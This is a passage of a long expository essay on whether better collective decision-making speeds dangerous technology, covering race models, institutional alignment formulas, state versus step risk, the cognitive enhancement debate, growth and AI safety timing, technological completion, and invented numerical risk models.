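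One alternative is to make losing less painful. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, nuclear powers promised to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that gave up pursuing nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, ask whether rivals in future technology races could make similar deals. Such a deal lowers what *Racing to the Precipice* calls enmity, because the side that stays behind still gets something it values.

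### Seeing the rival stop

All the models so far concern knowledge of capabilities. A government might instead want to know whether its rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop for good. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. As the leading technology advances, the hazard rate of a disaster that ruins both firms rises. If both stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

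While the two are level, racing remains tempting as long as:

proportional gain in profit from advancing > hazard rate

An illustrative example from Fudenberg and Koh's charts, taking their unit of time as a year, shows how much rivalry can matter. Advancing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 30 per cent a year even if its share of the market is fixed. If firms also compete for market share, a close race adds another 50 percentage points. The hazard rate starts at 20 per cent a year and grows by 40 per cent a year. Without competition for market share, the firms stop after about one year, and the total chance of disaster is 22 per cent. With it, they may continue for up to three and a half years, by which point the chance reaches 78 per cent. Two firms with perfect information and no wish for disaster can therefore still go much too far.

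The race at least has a limit, because each firm can see what the other does. Once the hazard outweighs the gain, each firm wants to stop if its rival does too. A firm that stops knows its rival will notice at once and stop as well. If the rival takes too long to notice, stopping means falling behind while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh show that with slow enough detection, both firms may race forever, and disaster is then certain. Faster detection rules this out, although each firm would still prefer to stop second.

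Trust also matters when each firm suspects that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes, and if it is high, they almost certainly stop. At levels in between, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may wait to find out, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

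Fudenberg and Koh's result is compatible with the earlier ones. Learning that a rival is close may encourage a firm to speed up, while learning that the rival has stopped may allow the firm to stop too. But an inspector who can confirm that a laboratory has stopped will often find out how far it got, so negotiators would want inspections that reveal as little as possible beyond whether work has stopped.

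*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some experimental evidence on how people behave. Its 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending it.

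Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a further analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest version of the analysis. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on what else the analysis included.

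This fits the idea that visible recklessness spreads and that visible restraint might too. It isn't strong evidence, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the models concern disasters that hurt everyone. Every player could see the rival's choices, so the experiment can't show whether secrecy would have been safer.

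### Better decisions in the service of bad aims

Rivalry can make well-meaning groups dangerous, but some groups also have harmful aims. In 2021 Lizka Vaintrob, then an intern at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguished two approaches to improving institutions. Value-neutral work, such as a public forecasting platform, improves decisions without trying to change institutions' aims or favouring those whose aims are good. Value-oriented work tries to improve an institution's aims or deliberately helps institutions whose aims are already good. A forecasting course open to anyone would be value-neutral, but offering it only to public health agencies would make it value-oriented.

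Vaintrob proposed a rough formula for the good an institution does:

benefit = value alignment × decision quality × other factors

Alignment can be negative, and the other factors include power. Take three invented institutions, and suppose that a new tool raises decision quality by a fifth everywhere, from 0.5 to 0.6:

| Institution | Alignment | Power | Benefit at quality 0.5 | Benefit at quality 0.6 |
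|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | 1 | +0.30 | +0.36 |
| B | +0.2 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| C | −0.5 | 2 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Total | | | −0.10 | −0.12 |

If a value-neutral tool makes every institution more effective by the same proportion, it multiplies their total effect, whether that total is good or bad. If two of three institutions do good but the third, the most powerful, does enough harm to outweigh them, the tool leaves the world slightly worse off, even though the first two each do more good with it.

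Helping A alone would raise the total from −0.10 to −0.04. Moving C's alignment from −0.5 to −0.4 would bring the total to zero without improving anyone's decisions. This is roughly why Vaintrob prefers value-oriented work, though changing the aims of a powerful institution may be much harder than giving it a forecasting tool.

Vaintrob guessed that institutions are at least slightly good on average. Most exist to benefit someone, and few set out to hurt anybody. She worried that a few might do an overwhelming amount of harm, and mentioned factory farming and research that makes viruses more dangerous. One reader thought she had drawn too many institutions as harmful, and suggested about a tenth instead of just under a third. But the number of harmful institutions matters less than how powerful they are and how much harm each does.

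Well-meaning institutions might also adopt better tools sooner than harmful ones. Vaintrob doubted this, since she knew of harmful institutions that were efficient and benign ones that were slow to change. Ian David Moss, who co-wrote the work on decision quality described at the start, replied that tools spread through professional networks, even when they are free to everyone. He thought Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was already reaching well-intentioned people disproportionately.

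In the example, if A and B gain the full fifth and C gains only a tenth, the total improves from −0.10 to −0.07. The tool does good as long as C gains less than four-fifths as much as the others. But Moss gave only an impression, with no figures, and a tool that works well probably won't stay within one network for long.

### Is most harm a mistake?

Another reader objected to Vaintrob's argument more fundamentally. The reader argued that factory farms don't want animals to suffer and virologists don't want a pandemic; these harms are side effects. Nearly every institution's aims also depend on humanity surviving, so institutions that get better at pursuing their aims should cause fewer catastrophes.

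This reply is strong for accidents caused by avoidable mistakes, such as Chernobyl and Bhopal. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite genetic evidence that the 1977–78 influenza epidemic probably came from a research laboratory. Nobody seems to have wanted that outcome, and better decisions might have prevented it.

Accidents could change the result in the three-institution example. Suppose that two-fifths of C's harm comes from accidents that C would also like to avoid, and that these fall by a fifth when its decision quality rises from 0.5 to 0.6. C's deliberate harm grows from 0.30 to 0.36, but its accidental harm falls from 0.20 to 0.16. The total then improves from −0.10 to −0.04. If only a tenth of C's harm were accidental, the tool would leave the total unchanged. The formula can therefore mislead if people count accidents as bad aims.

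But people sometimes cause harmful side effects knowingly. A factory farm that knows its animals suffer, and accepts this because it keeps costs down, won't stop when it gets a better forecasting tool, and may use the tool to expand. Many harms continue in this way because they fall on someone else. The clearest case is in the race models, where two well-informed teams can face a 42 per cent risk of disaster even though both would hate one and neither misjudges anything. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the teams need enforceable agreements rather than better judgement. The claim that most harm comes from error and failed cooperation therefore supports two different improvements, better judgement for the errors and enforceable agreements for the failures to cooperate.

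Malicious groups may be rarer than well-meaning ones, and incompetence has sometimes limited the damage they do. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo but harmed nobody, because it had used a vaccine strain. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, and purer gas would probably have killed many more. With better decision-making, the cult might have noticed these problems. The unilateralist's curse concerns mistakes by well-meaning people, but the risk from malicious groups also grows with the number able to act, since one competent group may be enough to cause great harm.

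The Soviet biological weapons programme combined error with harmful aims. In 1979, anthrax leaked from one of its facilities in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Better management would probably have prevented the leak, but it would also have given the Soviet Union a more effective biological weapon. Whether that would have been better overall depends on how likely the government was to use the weapon, and the accident record provides little evidence about that.

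Nobody has measured what shares of serious harm come from accidents, from side effects on other people and from malice. These shares may also change as technology advances. If small groups become able to build more destructive weapons, a fall in accidents could matter less than a few malicious people becoming more competent.

### How help can go wrong

Moss lists four ways in which an attempt to improve an institution might do more harm than good. First, the helpers may bring controversy to a reform that others could have carried out quietly. Second, the reform may be badly designed or carried out. Moss had seen institutions spend staff time collecting more information for decision-makers without making sure that anyone used it, so the work brought no benefit. Third, a failed attempt may use up an opportunity or spoil relationships that a better attempt would have needed, though failures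 sometimes help later attempts succeed. Fourth, the reform may work, but the institution may use its new ability for harmful ends.

Moss considers all four risks real but manageable if reformers are careful and work with people who know the institution well. That seems reasonable for the first three, which are ordinary risks of reform. It seems less reasonable for the fourth, because insiders can warn a reformer about office politics but are less well placed to judge whether the institution's success would be good for everyone else. The list also leaves out how rivals might respond to an institution's reforms.

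Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain's framework of benevolence, intelligence and power helps with the last of Moss's risks. Benevolence corresponds roughly to Vaintrob's alignment, and intelligence to decision quality. Keeping power separate matters because better decisions tend to increase it over time. A company that chooses better projects grows, and a government that plans better may win its wars. If better decisions raised C's power by a tenth while A's and B's stayed the same, the total in the table would fall from −0.12 to −0.18.

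The order of improvements can also matter. Vaintrob gives the example of an animal welfare group so inept that it turns the public against its cause. In her formula, the group's decision quality is negative, so making it more devoted to animals or giving it more money makes its effect worse. This group needs better judgement first, but for an institution with harmful aims, better judgement is the wrong place to start unless most of the harm it does is accidental.

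Neither Vaintrob's formula nor the framework of benevolence, intelligence and power accounts for competition. The formula adds up institutions as if each acted alone. In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team values a working machine and wants to avoid disaster, so all of them would probably count as fairly well aligned. The formula therefore implies that helping the weaker team should do good, but in the race between teams with capabilities of 1.6 and 1.0, that help doubled the risk of disaster.

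## Is it worse for dangerous technology to arrive sooner?

The worry that better decision-making will speed up risky technology assumes that, other things equal, a dangerous technology is riskier if it arrives sooner. Early arrival does leave less time to prepare, but waiting is also dangerous, because an asteroid might strike or governments might start a nuclear war in the meantime. To judge whether speed is bad, we have to separate the dangers of waiting from the dangers of change.

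### State risk and step risk

Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk builds up as long as the world stays in some vulnerable condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. If nobody can deflect them, Earth is more likely to suffer a large impact by 2030 than by 2029. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 4.9 per cent over fifty years and 9.5 per cent over a hundred.

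A step risk comes from a particular change and ends when the change is complete. Bostrom's example is the creation of superintelligence. He compares a step risk to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. A step risk depends on how well people have prepared, for instance whether they have learned to control a superintelligent machine.

Speed lowers state risk, as long as society is moving toward a safer situation. It affects step risk only by changing how prepared people are when the technology arrives. Suppose a dangerous technology is due in 60 years and people need 50 years to get ready for it. If better decisions make both processes one and a half times as fast, the technology arrives in 40 years and people are ready in about 33. But some preparation can't be hurried, such as a generation of officials learning to trust foreign inspectors. If preparation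 still takes 50 years, the technology arrives ten years before people are ready.

Bostrom makes the same point with an imaginary "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. It would change nothing, because every event would still happen in the same order and with the same preparation. He therefore considers a lever that speeds up technology and large political changes but leaves everyday life at its usual pace, so that fewer generations live between one great change and the next.

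He thinks state risk is fairly low now. If the world's technology stayed as it is, an existential catastrophe within ten years would be very unlikely. A ten-year delay would therefore add little state risk and might make later steps much safer.

Published estimates of existential risk seem to support him. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites a best guess of 0 to 0.05 per cent per century for human extinction from natural hazards. Researchers who include human causes have put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, or more than one in four. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can estimate such numbers reliably, but the gap is very wide. According to the EA Forum entry, most of the risk comes from moving to new conditions, because natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made ones tend to be step risks.

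That conclusion does not follow, because human-made dangers can also be state risks. Bostrom's own example is nuclear war, whose total probability grows the longer countries go without a reliable way to settle their disputes. A step can also create a new state risk. The atomic bomb took a few years to invent, and the danger of nuclear war it created has lasted for decades. A society that invents faster enters such conditions earlier, and benefits only if it also leaves them earlier.

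The order of inventions matters as well as their dates. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could protect people against dangerous nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules), but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. People would therefore face only the dangers of superintelligence if it came first, but the dangers of both in turn if nanotechnology did. He had made a similar argument in 2002. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped people attack with nanotechnology more than defend against it.

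### The dispute over cognitive enhancement

Philosophers have developed a version of this worry in a debate about cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, implants or genetic changes to make people think better. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu began the debate with a 2008 paper on what they called the perils of such enhancement. They argued that any large population includes a few people who want to do terrible harm, and that killing many people is easier than saving as many. As science advances, weapons of mass destruction become easier to build, so ever smaller groups can get them. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, but people's morals wouldn't improve at the same pace.

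Persson and Savulescu concluded that moral enhancement, meaning biological methods of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, is urgently needed. Until such methods exist and people use them, faster science makes things worse in one respect. In a later paper they wrote that perhaps millions of people would gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century.

The argument applies equally to tools for collective decisions, and might apply sooner. Genetically enhanced children would take twenty years or more to become scientists, while laboratories could start using a good forecasting tool within months.

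Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, replied that Persson and Savulescu's remedy of moral enhancement depends on the progress they fear. They had admitted that scientists would need to do much more research before any drug or genetic change could make people more altruistic, and cognitive enhancement might help scientists do that research. Fenton thought they had overstated the risks of enhancement and undervalued its benefits, and that it might be how humanity survives. On her account, the present is a state risk that slower science would prolong, because people already have terrible weapons and lack the morals to be trusted with them.

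Persson and Savulescu answered that even a very small risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. This makes it harder for ordinary benefits, such as better medicine, to justify faster science. But it doesn't settle whether science should go faster or slower, because slow science carries small risks of catastrophe too, such as a natural pandemic arriving before anyone could develop a treatment.

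The bioethicist John Harris is more optimistic about intelligence. He thinks people who reason better will mostly behave better, since much cruelty and prejudice rests on false beliefs. He also objects that opposing cognitive enhancement would delay discoveries that save lives. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that this delay would also threaten the development of moral enhancement.

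Harris's argument is weakest where it moves from knowing what is right to doing it. The scientists who made nerve gas for the cult Aum Shinrikyo were well educated, and better reasoning about chemistry would have made their attacks deadlier. Persson and Savulescu can accept that enhancement improves most people's behaviour, because they are worried about the few people whose behaviour it doesn't improve.

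Another reply is that nobody can improve thinking and morals separately, although *Superintelligence* and most writing about institutions treat them as separate. According to *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, making someone a better thinker partly means bringing about certain moral goods. An honest inquirer, for example, has to take other people's objections seriously. If this is right, work on decision quality may also improve a group's aims a little. The effect is probably limited, because a weapons scientist may listen carefully to a colleague's doubts about a detonator without caring about the people the weapon will kill.

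Persson and Savulescu's argument is weakest where it relies on moral enhancement as the solution. To protect the world, the treatment would have to reach the murderous minority, who have the least interest in taking it. Persson and Savulescu suggested making it compulsory, but a government would then have to find and treat nearly everyone. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers would barely reduce the risk from the easiest weapons, which suggests that coverage would need to be almost complete. This doesn't refute their warning about speed, but it makes it less likely that waiting for better morals would solve the problem.

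### Problems that need foresight

Bostrom's chapter on strategy in *Superintelligence* covers the same subject without assuming that the main danger is malice. He says that most of his remarks on cognitive enhancement apply equally to non-biological ways of making people better at finding the truth, individually or together. That category includes forecasting tools, prediction markets and most other methods that institutional reformers recommend.

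He asks whether humanity should prefer to prepare for a short time with more intelligence or for longer with about as much as it has now. His answer depends on the problem. Suppose people could predict a new weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The best preparation would be to stop fighting wars, and countries might have to learn to do that slowly, as the members of the European Union did after centuries of fighting one another. If greater intelligence didn't speed up this learning, enhancement would only make the weapon arrive sooner.

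Bostrom thinks controlling a superintelligence is a different kind of problem because nobody can gain direct experience of such a machine until it exists, and by then it may be too late to learn from mistakes. People would have to solve the problem mainly by reasoning about it in advance. Success would then depend on how much progress researchers had made on control by the time the machine arrived, and on how skilled people were at using the best available solutions and improvising the rest.

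Enhancement clearly helps with skill. Its effect on progress is harder to work out, because it also makes the machine arrive sooner. If enhancement speeds up all intellectual work equally, the faster work and the shorter time cancel out, and researchers do the same amount of work on control before the machine arrives. Bostrom gives two reasons for expecting a net gain. Work on control may depend on exceptional intellectual ability even more than building the machine does, because builders can make more use of trial and error. More capable people and societies are also more likely to notice that control is a serious problem and prioritize it. He tentatively concludes that enhancement is desirable, at least for this danger, and extends the conclusion to other risks that call for foresight and abstract reasoning.

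The weakest step is the claim that trial and error contributes little to control. Nielsen observes that AI companies often argue the opposite: they must build better systems to learn how to make them safe. The companies have a commercial reason to say so, but if they are even partly right, work on control needs experience as well as intelligence, and enhancement would favour that work less than Bostrom expected.

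Greater intelligence may also do less to make people cautious than he hopes. Luke Muehlhauser, who expected cognitive enhancement to be harmful on balance, pointed out that being smarter is not the same as being more rational. A brilliant engineer may be very bad at judging whether a machine should be built. Tools that improve judgement could encourage caution more than a drug that only raises intelligence, because a group that forecasts its own errors well is more likely to take them seriously.

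But Bostrom's argument fits collective tools less well in another respect. He expects enhancement to help most with problems that give little feedback. As 80,000 Hours noted, forecasting methods have their best record on well-defined questions about the near future, where feedback is plentiful. A society that adopted these methods might therefore speed up its engineering more than it improves its foresight.

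Gathering experience doesn't always take many years, either. Nielsen mentions the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed within a year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer planes. They learned from flights, so an industry that flew more could learn faster. Learning this way works when crashes are visible, the customers bear the risk and the world survives each mistake. It works badly for harms that are slow, hard to measure or spread over people who never bought the product.

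Preparation also depends on when people start to take a danger seriously. Bostrom describes an argument, which he traces to the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, for starting research on a dangerous technology at once. On this argument, society will prepare only when it sees a large research effort under way. An effort that starts early will take longer to succeed because its tools are still primitive, so people will have a longer warning. Bostrom doesn't endorse this argument, and its weak point is the assumption that a large effort produces a public response. The Manhattan Project was enormous but secret, so it gave the public no time to prepare.

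### Economic growth

The same question came up in a dispute about economic growth. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years arguing that advanced AI could be catastrophic, wrote on the forum LessWrong that slower growth might give humanity a better chance. He thought faster growth would bring advanced AI sooner and leave less time for safety research, though he was not against prosperity itself.

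His argument depends on how well people can divide up the work. He thought that safety research consisted largely of insights that build on one another, so adding researchers would help only so much. Researchers working on powerful AI in general, he thought, could divide more of their work and make more use of raw computing power. *Superintelligence* gives some support to the point about computing. Faster computers let programmers use brute force where they would otherwise need to understand what they were doing, and the resulting systems may be harder to control.

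Suppose a dangerous machine takes 1,000 person-years to build, so 50 people will finish it in 20 years. Making it safe takes ten insights, each of which depends on the one before and takes two years, so the safety researchers will also finish in 20 years. If economic growth doubles the number of people in both fields, the builders will finish in ten years, but the safety researchers will still need 20.

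Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, replied that Yudkowsky had the direction of the effect wrong. Growth without a rise in population means each person gets more done, not that more people work side by side. In the example, if growth doubles what every researcher achieves in a year, each insight takes one year instead of two. The builders and the safety researchers then both finish in ten years, so growth hasn't put safety behind. Grace thought it might even put safety ahead, because each researcher would get more done before retiring and being replaced by a beginner. That should help most in fields where every idea builds on the last.

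The dispute depends on how growth affects research. Yudkowsky's weakest step is treating growth as if it mainly supplied more workers, and Grace's is assuming that the number of AI researchers wouldn't change much. A richer economy can pay for more research, and companies may put most of the new money into products and very little into safety. Grace's argument also requires growth to make hard thinking more productive, but better computers might save an engineer months of work without helping a theorist find the next idea faster. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say who is right about whether growth helps or harms overall.

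Growth may also change how much danger people accept. Nielsen notes that companies introduced leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs with little oversight, while many new products now face much stricter checks. He suggests that part of the slowdown in economic growth since about 1970 may result from better institutions for handling risk. If so, growth eventually produces a society that chooses to go more slowly. Nielsen presents this only as plausible, and mentions the economist Robert Gordon's rival explanation, that the most important inventions, such as the internal combustion engine, can be made only once.

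Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought that people who expect progress to be very valuable for the future because it improved life in the past were confusing reaching a good condition sooner with reaching a better one. If humanity will eventually discover nearly everything useful anyway, getting there ten years earlier hardly affects people living ten thousand years from now. Faster general progress also brings forward both the dangers that people create and the means of dealing with them. It helps most against dangers whose timing doesn't depend on progress, such as asteroid strikes, but these are rare. He therefore considered it more important to change which kinds of progress happen faster than to change the overall rate.

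If Christiano is right, both the hopes and the fears about general progress seem exaggerated. His weakest assumption is that faster progress leads to much the same outcome. If the balance of power when a technology arrives decides who controls it for centuries, a difference of ten years could have permanent effects. An atomic bomb that arrived in 1955 instead of 1945 would not have ended the Second World War, and a different government might have built it first.

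His argument also gives most of its weight to the distant future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has much more reason to want a cure for cancer ten years sooner.

### Which people count, and how dangerous the present is

Bostrom discusses two perspectives on this question in *Superintelligence*. From the impersonal perspective, people who might exist in the future count as much as people who already do, so a delay that makes humanity slightly more likely to survive is worth a great deal. From a person-affecting perspective, the only people who count are those who exist already or will exist whatever we choose. Nearly all of them will die within about a century unless medicine advances enormously, so they may have good reason to accept some risk of catastrophe for faster progress.

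The case for speed weakens as people's other prospects improve. *Superintelligence 27*, notes for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, points out that people now alive have much more to lose from a catastrophe once they have a reasonable chance of living much longer. They should then be careful about trading safety for speed.

Bostrom has since examined the person-affecting case, which considers the interests of existing people, in a working paper on the best time to build superintelligence. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), the paper makes a mathematical case for cautious acceleration. The article's title sums up his advice as "Swift to Harbor, Slow to Berth". This doesn't contradict his earlier preference for delay, which he reached by counting future people equally. People who agree on every fact about a technology can still disagree about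 when it should arrive if they give future people different weight.

They could also disagree about how dangerous it is to wait. *Superintelligence 27* reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei to Bostrom's low estimate of present risk. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of another civilisation, so something must stop nearly every star from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. This obstacle is called the Great Filter. There is nothing to fear from it if it lies in humanity's past, for instance because life hardly ever begins, but if it lies ahead, most civilisations at our stage fail.

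Amodei argues that an AI that destroyed its makers and spread across the galaxy would be as visible as its makers would have been. We see no sign of either, which suggests that something else stops civilisations, probably before they build such machines. If so, people should worry less about AI and more about other dangers, including ones nobody has thought of.

This would strengthen the case for speed if the unknown danger were a state risk. But it might equally be a step risk, such as a discovery that ruins every civilisation that makes it, and then hurrying wouldn't help. One member of the reading group replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation without then spreading through space. Another thought the known risks were too small to explain the silence, and took this as evidence that the filter lies in the past. The argument gives a reason to be less confident that waiting is safe,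 but it can't show how dangerous waiting is.

### If every technology comes eventually

People who think it pointless to slow a technology down often say that someone will build it sooner or later. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a careful version of this idea. He proposes that if scientific and technological work doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide.

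If the conjecture is true, better collective decisions affect when a dangerous technology arrives, but not whether it does. Speed then matters only through its effects on state risk, preparation, the order of inventions and who has power at the time. If the conjecture is false, a faster society might build dangerous things that a slower one would never build.

Sandberg explains in *Differential Technology Development* that the conjecture can't be true of every machine, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while any civilisation has limited time and materials. There must therefore be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He considers this less important than whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability that somebody wanted. Charles Babbage, for example, designed a programmable mechanical calculator in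 the nineteenth century, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

Even if a technology will be invented eventually, that can take a very long time. Paper lanterns that rose on hot air were apparently in use before 200 AD, but nobody flew in a hot-air balloon until 1783. If some dangerous inventions also go unnoticed for centuries after they become possible, a society that became much better at finding useful ideas could invent them much sooner.

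Cremer and Kemp think many researchers on existential risk treat technology as if it developed almost by itself, a view called technological determinism. Their examples are Bostrom's conjecture and the softer claim that military and economic competition will force states to build anything that gives them a strong advantage. They say that people who hold these views look for ways to survive dangerous technologies and seldom ask how to stop them. They add that researchers who believe the world can't avoid building such technologies already believe humanity is locked into the kind of fixed future that many of them say they fear.

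Cremer and Kemp give examples of social choices that changed the course of technology. Early factory owners could get more dependable and efficient power from water than from coal, but they chose steam engines because these could be placed in towns, where there were plenty of desperate workers. During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds to try to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt its enemy's supply lines. A 1976 convention then prohibited hostile changes to the weather, and Cremer and Kemp think it curbed further research.

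Sandberg also counts the weather convention as a success, but notes that the technology was limited and unreliable. Governments may have given up little by banning it. The same may be true of human reproductive cloning, which most countries banned but hardly anyone wanted. The 1995 agreement against blinding laser weapons is more impressive, because the Red Cross believed that manufacturers were about to produce them. However, armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors.

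Nielsen responds to Bostrom's 2002 claim that it is probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen suggests that public opposition to nuclear power stopped or greatly delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology, even though nuclear power as a whole survived. The opposition did this mostly by raising the cost of development, so companies explored far fewer designs than they might have. He compares imperfect bans to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having.

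Nielsen's other example depends on a bottleneck. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018 the United States began pressing for limits on ASML's sales to China, and the restrictions were still in force when Nielsen wrote in January 2024. People in the industry told him that ASML's lead was surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks catching up might take well over a decade.

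None of these examples disproves the conjecture, because it sets no deadline. A technology held back for fifty years could still appear in the next fifty, which also makes the conjecture hard to test. The examples do count against the stronger belief that trying to slow a technology is useless, which Bostrom also rejects. He points out that scientists often say it is futile to cut research funding, because others will do the work anyway, but almost never say it is futile to increase it. He also allows that technological work might stop before people have discovered everything. Cremer and Kemp's criticism therefore applies better to researchers who treat the conjecture as a reason for fatalism than to the conjecture itself.

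A temporary delay can also be enough to reduce a step risk. If safety researchers need ten more years, a ban that lasts ten years gives them enough time, even if somebody breaks it in the eleventh. But the ban would be useless if they spent that time waiting for the danger to look more urgent.

None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective, but he finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, few people want it, and one authority can decide and enforce the rule. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, the rewards are high, and many parties are involved. In the 1990s, for example, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but anyone could copy the code. Bans restrain research and business more than the technology itself, because scientists need funding and companies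 fear lawsuits, while criminals are already breaking the law.

Better collective decision-making could improve some of these conditions. Governments that negotiate well can act more like a single authority, and good monitoring makes equipment easier to find. But better decision-making can't make a virus as hard to produce as enriched uranium. A society that shares technical knowledge efficiently may also make dangerous work cheaper and easier to hide.

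## Calculating the balance

Developing risky technology faster shortens the world's exposure to some dangers but leaves less time to prepare for others, so the net effect depends on the size of each change. Nobody has good figures for either. A small model can still show which figures matter, though all the numbers in this one are invented.

### A model with two speeds

Suppose a dangerous technology is due in T years. Better decisions multiply the speed of development by s, so it arrives after T/s years. They also multiply the amount of preparation people do each year by w. When the technology arrives, people have therefore done this much preparation, measured in years of work at today's rate:

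P = wT / s

Until then the world faces a state risk, the kind that grows with waiting, at a hazard rate of h a year. The arrival itself carries a step risk, r, which shrinks as people prepare:

r = 0.4 × e^(−P/40)

chance of survival = e^(−hT/s) × (1 − r)

With no preparation, the arrival has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Forty years of work at today's rate cuts this to 14.7 per cent. If T is 40 and h is 0.002, or 0.2 per cent a year, the results are:

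| Speed of development, s | Rate of preparation, w | Years until arrival | Step risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 14.7% | 21.3% |
| 1.25 | 1 | 32 | 18.0% | 23.1% |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 32 | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 32 | 12.0% | 17.5% |

If only development speeds up, total risk rises by almost two percentage points. If preparation speeds up just as much, people are exactly as ready as they would have been and have spent eight fewer years exposed to other dangers.

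With s at 1.25, the break-even value of w is about 1.14. It is below 1.25 because the shorter wait cuts the chance of a catastrophe before the technology arrives, from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent. People can therefore be as safe overall with 36.5 years' worth of preparatory work instead of 40.

If h is zero, an earlier arrival avoids no danger, so preparation has to speed up as much as development does, and the break-even value is 1.25. It is also 1.25 if the old dangers continue after the technology arrives. If h is 0.1 per cent a year, the break-even value is 1.19, and if h is about 0.5 per cent, faster development does no harm even if preparation doesn't speed up.

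Suppose that half of all preparation can't be hurried, and that better decisions speed up the other half by a quarter. Total preparation then speeds up by only an eighth, and total risk is 21.5 per cent, slightly higher than with no reform. If no preparation can go faster, total risk stays at 23.1 per cent however good the decisions are.

### What a delay is worth

The economist Li Gan has worked out a rule for the opposite case, in which a company developing advanced AI pauses to do safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds up the hazard rate over time to get a cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). If the company later resumes the path it would have followed anyway, a short pause saves, per month:

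(share of later hazard that a month's research removes × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

Gan's scenario takes its main judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development takes 18 months at full speed. At the start, the hazard still ahead is 1.386. A month of research removes roughly a twelfth of that, while standing still for the month adds only about 0.002, so the pause is clearly worth it. By month 16 a pause is no longer worth it, because the company is already running a dangerous system and little hazard remains for research to reduce. If the research achieved nothing, pausing would add risk at any date.

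In the invented model with 40 years to go, delay also lowers risk only up to a point. At best, it brings total risk down to 19.1 per cent, when the technology arrives around year 67. Risk is lower in the last row of the table, where the technology arrives in year 32 but people prepare one and a half times as fast. At least with these numbers, a society that could choose between that reform and a perfectly timed delay should choose the reform.

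### When only the level of technology matters

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask how faster growth affects the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe. They begin with state risk alone. The hazard rate, δ(A), depends only on the level of technology, A, and the chance of surviving for good is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative hazard over the whole future. Since a growing civilisation passes each level of technology once, X can be added up by level instead of by year:

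X = total, over all levels, of δ(A) × time spent at level A

Faster growth means a society spends less time at each stage of development. Suppose a society must pass through three stages of fifty years each, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 per cent a year, before it becomes safe. Its cumulative hazard is 0.25, which gives a 22 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it moves twice as fast, the chance is 12 per cent. People living in the faster society might still think speeding up was a mistake, because in year 30 they would already be in the most dangerous stage, which the slower society would not reach for another twenty years.

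This depends on the hazard rate eventually falling towards zero, and quickly enough for X to be finite. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping technological development wouldn't prevent it in this model, because even a small hazard makes catastrophe certain if it lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that returning to the technology of 1924 would mostly make people live through the nuclear standoffs again.

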